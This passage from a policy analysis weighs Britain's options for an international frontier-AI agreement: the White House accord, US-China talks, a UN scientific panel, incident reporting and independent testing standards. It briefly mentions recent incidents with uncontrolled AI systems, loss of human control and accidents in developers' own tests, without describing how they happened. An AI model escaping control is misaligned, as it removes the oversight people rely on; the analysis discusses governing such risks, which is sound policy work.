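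Companies are also supporting less demanding texts in Britain. Executives from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia attended a reception at Buckingham Palace on 4 December, where King Charles launched the Dumfries House Principles for AI. The National reports that the principles include shared responsibility for "foreseeable harms" but are not meant to shape regulation. Amodei goes further than the King or the prime minister. His November essay proposed measures to manage the pace of frontier development, which Burnham's four guardrails do not cover.

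### Other places to negotiate

Several other bodies are working on the same questions, so a government or company that dislikes one text can point to another. The most awkward alternative for Britain is the White House accord of September 2026, in which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia promised to apply safety measures voluntarily. TVN24's *Apel w sprawie AI. Pionierzy chcą nowego organu* reports that the accord has no enforcement mechanism, but American officials can still say that they already have an agreement with the companies that matter most. Burnham would have to show what his Compact adds. The most likely answer is independent checks by foreign experts, though Washington may like that part least.

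Washington and Beijing also have their own dialogue on AI, which grew out of the September talks about a communication channel. It is the right place to discuss limits on development, because those two governments could change most of the incentives on their own. Britain is not a member, so it can help only by supplying ideas, such as ways to verify compliance without exposing model weights. If the dialogue produced an agreement, the G20 could extend parts of it to other countries. If the two governments quarrelled, the Manchester summit would probably produce another text as mild as New Delhi's.

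By contrast, the UN General Assembly can set up a body without American consent, as it did with its scientific panel on AI, but it cannot make an American company admit an inspector. The panel released its first brief, on AI safety and the loss of human control, the day Støre and Stubb launched their call. WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) reports that Guterres welcomed both and urged AI laboratories and safety institutes to share their expertise with the panel. AISI could therefore share its methods with the UN while Burnham sought the G20's support. This would give countries outside the G20, such as Kenya, a say.

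The next AI summit is in Geneva in June 2027, five months before the one in Manchester. LaForge and Orr want middle powers to agree on red lines before Geneva. If the Norway–Finland signatories did so, Britain would have to decide again whether to sign, and it would have much less time left in which it could say it was waiting for the US.

Some people think governments should not be negotiating at all. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin campaign group, argues that a global agreement takes years while companies carry on. According to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he wants the EU and the United States to use existing law against developers, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions. TVN24 reports that Virkkunen has also said the EU's AI Act is enough to manage the risk of uncontrolled systems. The Act is enough only if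 the courts agree that it covers accidents in a developer's own tests, and Britain has no such law to enforce.

Scientists from 34 countries, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, disagree. In an open letter in October, they called for a new institution to set standards for the whole industry and keep a register of serious incidents. They consider voluntary promises insufficient and want developers to keep the most advanced models off outside networks at first. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, refused to sign because he blames the recent incidents mainly on engineering mistakes. Even if he is right, an incident register could help developers learn from one another's mistakes.

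### Standards first, agreement later

Some British officials want Britain to begin with technical standards, according to Enikos. Experts are already discussing or writing many of these, and AI companies would largely police their own compliance. A formal global agreement on regulation would come later, because the United States, China or both would probably resist it.

There is a good case for this order. Agreeing on test methods and incident forms is mostly a coordination problem, so countries gain by adopting common ones even if the US does not take part. The American government also has less reason to object, since it endorsed voluntary measures in New Delhi and its institute helps write testing guidance. Takaichi's point that states may monitor models differently would not prevent this, because Japan could use a common test without adopting another country's law.

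But letting companies regulate themselves contradicts Burnham's claim that governments must take the biggest decisions. It would also repeat the weakness of the Seoul commitments, under which companies wrote their own thresholds and later loosened some of them. A standard for how to run a test does not determine which results should stop a release.

Progress might be too slow as well. Andrew Strait, who led AISI's work on societal resilience until August 2026, said fully developed standards would take years. The international network's first guide took until July 2026 and left out most tests for severe risks. If governments waited for finished standards before discussing an agreement, they would probably have only another declaration to sign in Manchester.

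Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's argument also suggests that ministers might mistake compliance with undemanding standards for a sign that voluntary measures were working. Companies would probably comply well with such standards, but that would be almost no evidence of how they would behave when a test result threatened to delay a valuable release. Stronger evidence would be a company postponing a model because it had failed an agreed test.

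Britain could reduce these risks by drafting a short agreement on incident reporting and independent checks while AISI and its partners wrote the standards. Leaders could sign it before every technical detail was ready. Governments that wanted to go further could accept an additional chapter on testing before release, which others could join later. This arrangement, shown in the last row of the table, would give the Norway–Finland signatories a reason to bring their demands to Manchester.

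It would also help to set a date after which Britain would go ahead with whoever was willing, as Axworthy did with the mine ban. A deadline weakens the bargaining power of a government that wants to delay or dilute the text, but only if others believe Britain will keep to it. After the Paris and New Delhi summits, other governments have reason to doubt that Britain would sign without Washington. Signing the Norway–Finland call, which is still open, would be the quickest way to change their minds.
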